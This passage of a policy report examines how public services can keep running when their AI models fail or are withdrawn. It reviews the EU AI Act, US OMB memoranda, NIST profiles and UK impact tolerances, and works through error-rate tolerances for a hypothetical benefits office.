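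Contracts can require suppliers to give long notice before retiring a model, keep an old version available and help the customer move to a competitor. In this case, the contract also caused the dispute. The "all lawful uses" clause removes the risk that a supplier's terms will forbid something the military considers necessary. It may also reduce the number of suppliers willing to bid and, judging by Henderson's warning, those who remain will be less willing to object. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" changes to Claude's design. A buyer with that fear would gain little from a contractual promise, so a working alternative was more useful to the Pentagon than better terms.

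Regular practice at switching models makes the other remedies usable. A second contract would help little on the day of a ban if nobody had adapted the prompts, obtained the security approvals or connected the model to the payment software. The benefits office could send 5% of its forms, or 500 a day, to the reserve model all year. It would have to pay for a second service and maintain two sets of prompts, but it would see every day how the two models differ and would discover any lapsed approval or broken connection while the main model was still working. Once or twice a year, it could send all its forms to the reserve model for a day, because a model that can process 500 forms may still fail to process 10,000 before the payments are due.

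## What laws and standards require

Amsterdam chose to test its fraud model before relying on it, and NOAA chose to keep its physics-based forecasts. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to make some of these precautions compulsory. The most detailed rules, in the European Union's AI Act, do not apply until December 2027. The strictest resilience rules already in force cover banks and insurers, not public services.

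| Text | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems | Adopted in 2024, applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies using AI | Issued in April 2025, with a compliance deadline of 3 April 2026 |
| Memorandum M-25-22 | US federal agencies buying AI | Covers contracts put out to bid since autumn 2025 |
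| NIST's AI framework and its profiles | Nobody, because they are voluntary | Framework under revision, critical-infrastructure profile planned |
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Fully in force since March 2025 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms in the EU | Applies since January 2025 |

### Oversight, backups and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

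The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, is both provider and deployer.

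Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

Unlike a robot arm, a benefits model has no obvious safe state, because families may receive no money while it is off. Whether stopping the model is safe depends on what the benefits office does next, and the provider cannot build that into the software.

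Automation bias raises a similar problem. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for staff to be aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as the caseload or a rule that staff need a manager's approval to disagree with the computer.

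Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. They can achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because of the word "may", a provider can apparently comply without a backup if the system is robust in some other way.

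The article also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops more broadly, as cycles in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Sepsis alerts create such a loop even if the software never learns between versions. It is unclear from the article's wording whether the rule covers yearly retraining, but the general duty to perform consistently probably does.

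Providers must also address attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Prompt injection seems to belong in the second group.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A benefits office would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it had reason to think the system posed a risk. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be far too short for benefits. Michigan's agency finished reviewing its fraud findings two years after it stopped making them automatically, and some of the cases were nearly four years old.

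### Systems the Act may miss

High-risk status depends on a system's purpose more than on how many services would fail with it. Smart Check would clearly qualify. Annex III also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but a 2026 amendment limits these to systems whose providers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Cloudflare's bot filter would probably fall outside that definition, even though its failure disabled many websites. Annex III does not list weather forecasting either.

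The benefits office's form reader is a harder case. The Act exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" and pose no significant risk, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Reading an income figure from a scanned form fits well. But the figure largely determines what a family receives, which is a good reason to reject the exemption. If the office accepted the exemption, Article 15 would not cover the model that put 30,000 wrong figures into its records.

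### A 2030 deadline for existing public systems

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The lawmakers said they postponed the rules because late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

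Public authorities get longer to comply for systems they already use. A city that starts using a benefits model on 1 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then, but a city that starts a day later must comply immediately. This rewards early installation and may also discourage authorities from updating ageing models. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, an office might postpone it to keep its exemption, even when its model has drifted and needs retraining.

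### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. One of them, M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to National Law Review's summary, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who oversee them and give people a way to appeal.

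The memorandum also requires a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly, and a fail-safe where practicable. This duty is more direct than Article 15's because it falls on the body that runs the service. But claimants also need that body to have a plan to keep paying them when it stops using a model.

Agencies can avoid some of these duties. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* explains that small, short pilots may be exempt, and that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Waivers for critical operations are worrying because a fallback matters most there. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes.

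By 3 April 2026, agencies had to follow the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline completely. Agencies may reclassify a use to correct a mistake or to avoid the work, and a count of compliant agencies does not distinguish between the two.

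FedScoop listed the Department of Veterans Affairs among the agencies that had met the requirements. But the department had not classed its clinical chat assistants as high-impact, so the minimum practices did not apply to them. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan's unemployment agency.

The other memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement. It directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor by including contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, and to secure the right to monitor performance. Those terms help an agency whose supplier raises its prices or retires a model, but they would help less against a sudden ban like the one on Anthropic.

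### NIST's planned profiles

NIST adapts its general frameworks to particular fields in documents called profiles. A preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, covers three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. It follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which includes responding to incidents and recovering from them. That makes it useful against attacks such as a poisoned model or a hijacked assistant, but less suited to failures that no attacker caused, such as a model mishandling a new claim form or a new disease.

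The planned critical-infrastructure profile comes closer to addressing those problems. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs the profile should address. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that operators check for "changes in the environment outside verified regions of validity". For a hurricane model, that could mean a warning whenever a storm's pressure is lower than any in the training data.

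The note also lists deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Many language models do not work this way, so an operator who took the requirement literally could not use them for some tasks. The note is two pages long and contains no thresholds or tests.

In December 2025, agencies from the US and six allied countries published more specific guidance for operators who use AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. This guidance is also not binding. Utility Dive reports that fail-safes are one of its four principles.

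### Impact tolerances in finance

British financial regulators assume that systems will fail and require firms to prepare. A firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the greatest disruption it will accept. It must then map the people, software and suppliers each service depends on, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. For example, a bank might set a four-hour limit on card payment outages, then test whether it could restore payments in that time after losing a data centre.

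Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that resilience rules are not properly connected to the rules on AI. The AI Act and NIST's framework address whether a system is trustworthy, while the resilience rules address whether a service can continue when that system fails. Even if a model is accurate, fair and well documented, the service may have no way to run without it.

Shelby's main objection to a tolerance measured in hours is that it misses silent failure. In his example, a lender moves into a new market and its credit-scoring model gradually becomes wrong about the new customers. The firm records no breach because the service never goes down. Shelby wants firms to set a tolerance for correctness as well, by deciding in advance how bad a model's answers can get before it counts as failed.

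The contrast is somewhat overstated. Article 15 does deal with faults and redundancy, and Shelby describes an impact tolerance as a limit on the "duration or extent" of disruption, which leaves room for a measure of wrong answers. The problem seems to be mostly in how firms apply the rules. His paper relies on reasoning and invented cases rather than a survey of firms' actual tolerances, so it does not show how common the problem is.

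He is most persuasive on fallbacks, writing that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He sorts AI components into three groups: those a firm can replace with another model, those it can drop by returning to a simpler process, and those it cannot do without. The benefits office could claim that caseworkers would replace its form reader, but it has far too few of them, so the form reader belongs in the third group until the office finds a simpler process.

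### Two tolerances for a benefits service

The benefits office could use the same method, although no financial regulator supervises it. The office's model reads 10,000 forms a day and passes 5% of them to ten caseworkers, who have room for 100 more than they normally receive.

Suppose the office normally finishes each form two working days before the payment is due. In principle, it could lose the model for 16 working hours without paying anyone late. But one eight-hour day without the model leaves 9,400 forms waiting. If the restarted model can read them overnight, it will pass 470 to the caseworkers, who need nearly five working days to clear them. (The earlier figure of 94 days was for clearing the whole backlog by hand.) The office would still be behind if a second outage came in the same week, so it sets its first tolerance at 8 working hours in any week.

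For the second tolerance, suppose that 2% of decisions are wrong in a normal week. Each additional percentage point adds 100 wrong decisions a day, which is as many as the caseworkers can correct in a day with their spare capacity. If the office decides that no claimant should wait more than 15 working days for a correction, it can accept 1,500 extra wrong decisions. An error rate of 5% would produce that many in five working days:

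(0.05 − 0.02) × 10,000 × 5 = 1,500

The second tolerance is therefore 5% of decisions wrong over five working days.

To measure this, the office can use the daily sample suggested earlier, in which two extra caseworkers decide 100 random forms without the model. In a normal week they will find about 10 errors in 500 forms. The office switches to its fallback if they find 20 or more in the latest five days. That threshold, 4%, is deliberately below the tolerance because a small sample can show a lower error rate than the true one. If the true rate were 5%, the sample would contain at least 20 errors in about 87% of weeks, but at least 25 in only about half of them. At the normal error rate, chance alone would produce 20 or more errors in about one week in 300.

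If a new form raises the error rate to 10%, the sample has about a 90% chance of triggering the switch by the end of the second day. By then the model will have made about 1,600 extra wrong decisions, slightly more than the office wanted to accept. If nobody noticed for 30 days, it would make 24,000 extra wrong decisions.

Three events show why the office needs both figures:

| Event | Working hours unavailable (limit 8) | Decisions wrong over five days (limit 5%) |
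|---|---|---|
| Computer failure lasting six hours | 6 | 2% |
| New form misread | 0 | 10% |
| Model off for a week, last month's payments repeated | 0 | 8% |

An office with only the first tolerance would record no breach in any of these cases. The third row assumes that 8% of claimants' circumstances have changed since last month. The fallback in that row exceeds the second limit but may still be the right choice, because the office knows that all these payments are provisional and can recalculate them later. The office should therefore set a separate, higher limit for its fallback and a date by which it must correct the payments.

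A limit on the error rate can also let uncorrected errors accumulate. At 4%, the office would stay within its tolerance indefinitely, but there would be 200 extra errors a day and caseworkers could correct only 100. After a year of 250 working days, 25,000 errors would be waiting for correction. A limit on the number of uncorrected errors would cover this case.

Shelby acknowledges that such monitoring is much harder when the model runs on a supplier's computers and may change without notice. The office can still sample decisions, because this involves checking the model's answers and doesn't require access to its internal workings.

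### Bounded autonomy

A tolerance limits how much harm a service may do before someone intervenes. Operators can also limit what a machine may do alone. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call this bounded autonomy and describe four arrangements for critical infrastructure:

- The machine acts alone within fixed safety limits, as when it balances an electricity grid within milliseconds.
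- The machine acts while a person watches and can take over, which suits predictive maintenance.
- The machine has to wait for a person's approval, which suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore power after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits and make the strategic choices, which suits a crisis.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that neither machines nor people are reliable enough alone in a crisis. A model may meet a situation unlike its training data, while people under stress take in less information and make more mistakes. People are still better at interpreting unfamiliar situations and weighing values, so one service may need several ways of dividing control between people and machines, and a way to switch between them. ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification they cite, similarly emphasizes the need for people to be able to observe a system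 and take control of it in time.

The paper is mainly about robots, and it uses argument, not experiment, to assign tasks to the four arrangements. But the scheme identifies what was wrong in Michigan, where software acted alone on accusations that could cost people their tax refunds and wages. It is less helpful with silent failures, because a plan to hand over control in a crisis works only if somebody recognises the crisis.

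### Objections to these duties

Critics can reasonably call the legal duties vague, since "appropriate" accuracy and "as resilient as possible" do not specify how many errors a provider's system may make. Defenders usually reply that technical standards will supply the detail. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards as a way to turn legal requirements into concrete processes, and the EU postponed its deadlines partly to wait for them. There is also a case for open wording. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules because the technology changes within months.

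Impact tolerances offer a compromise. The law could require each operator to choose, justify and publish its own acceptable error rate, rather than fix one rate for weather warnings, sepsis alerts and benefits. Operators might choose lenient rates, but publishing them would be awkward for, say, a benefits office that accepted errors in 20% of its decisions.

The cost objection is stronger for small bodies. A 2024 workshop report, CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, highlights the unequal resources of infrastructure operators, and a small water company cannot run a monitoring team like a national bank's. Limiting the heaviest duties to high-impact uses, as M-25-21 does, helps. Shelby also suggests that firms add AI to their existing register of services and suppliers instead of creating a second one. Some measures, such as the benefits office's daily sample, are cheap.

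Rules can also delay useful systems. AI ensembles forecast the track of Hurricane Isaias better than physics-based ones, and a two-year approval process would have kept them from forecasters in 2026. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) worry more about the harm from waiting to add safeguards. They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with attacks ever since. They want operators to apply established resilience practices to AI now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

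They give two reasons why reversing will get harder. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be left who can step in. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other. Electricity grids increasingly use AI, and AI needs data centres with power, water and telecommunications, so a power cut could disable a model that engineers need to restore the power. The comparison with the internet does not prove that AI will follow the same course, but the US Agriculture Department official said his agency no longer has the staff to review AI's work.

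Some safeguards don't delay adoption, so the two concerns conflict less than they seem to. NOAA introduced its AI forecasts without waiting for proof that they could handle record storms, which was safe because the physics-based forecasts kept running. A duty to maintain a working fallback would slow adoption less than a duty to prove in advance that the model will not fail. A fallback does reduce the savings, since the agency has to pay for both systems.

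### What auditors have found

Audits since 2024 suggest that many public bodies lack basic information these rules assume they have. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and for about a third they did not know whether the system performed as expected. Without knowing a system's normal error rate, an office could not set a tolerance for wrong decisions.

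The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the tax office's arrangements for governing and monitoring its AI were only partly effective. In the United States, GAO reviewed federal agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure in December 2024 and found that none fully measured both the likelihood and severity of harm, and none fully matched safeguards to the risks. These audits examined inventories and risk assessments much more closely than fallbacks, so they are weak evidence of how many services could run without their models.

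An auditor can establish from documents that a plan exists, who signed it and when, but not whether the caseworkers in the plan still know how to assess a claim or whether there are enough of them. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* calls this an "institutional mirage", in which a system looks governed on paper but relies on staff and infrastructure that are often the first to fail under stress.

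Auditors can test for this at little expense. They can have the office switch off the model for a day and count the forms left unprocessed, or give caseworkers 50 old claims to decide without the model. They can also pick a payment from 18 months ago and ask which version of the model produced it. Michigan's agency might well have passed an audit of its documents, because it had written decision rules, notification letters and an appeals procedure. An auditor who called 20 of the people it had accused would probably have found some who had never seen their notification letter.
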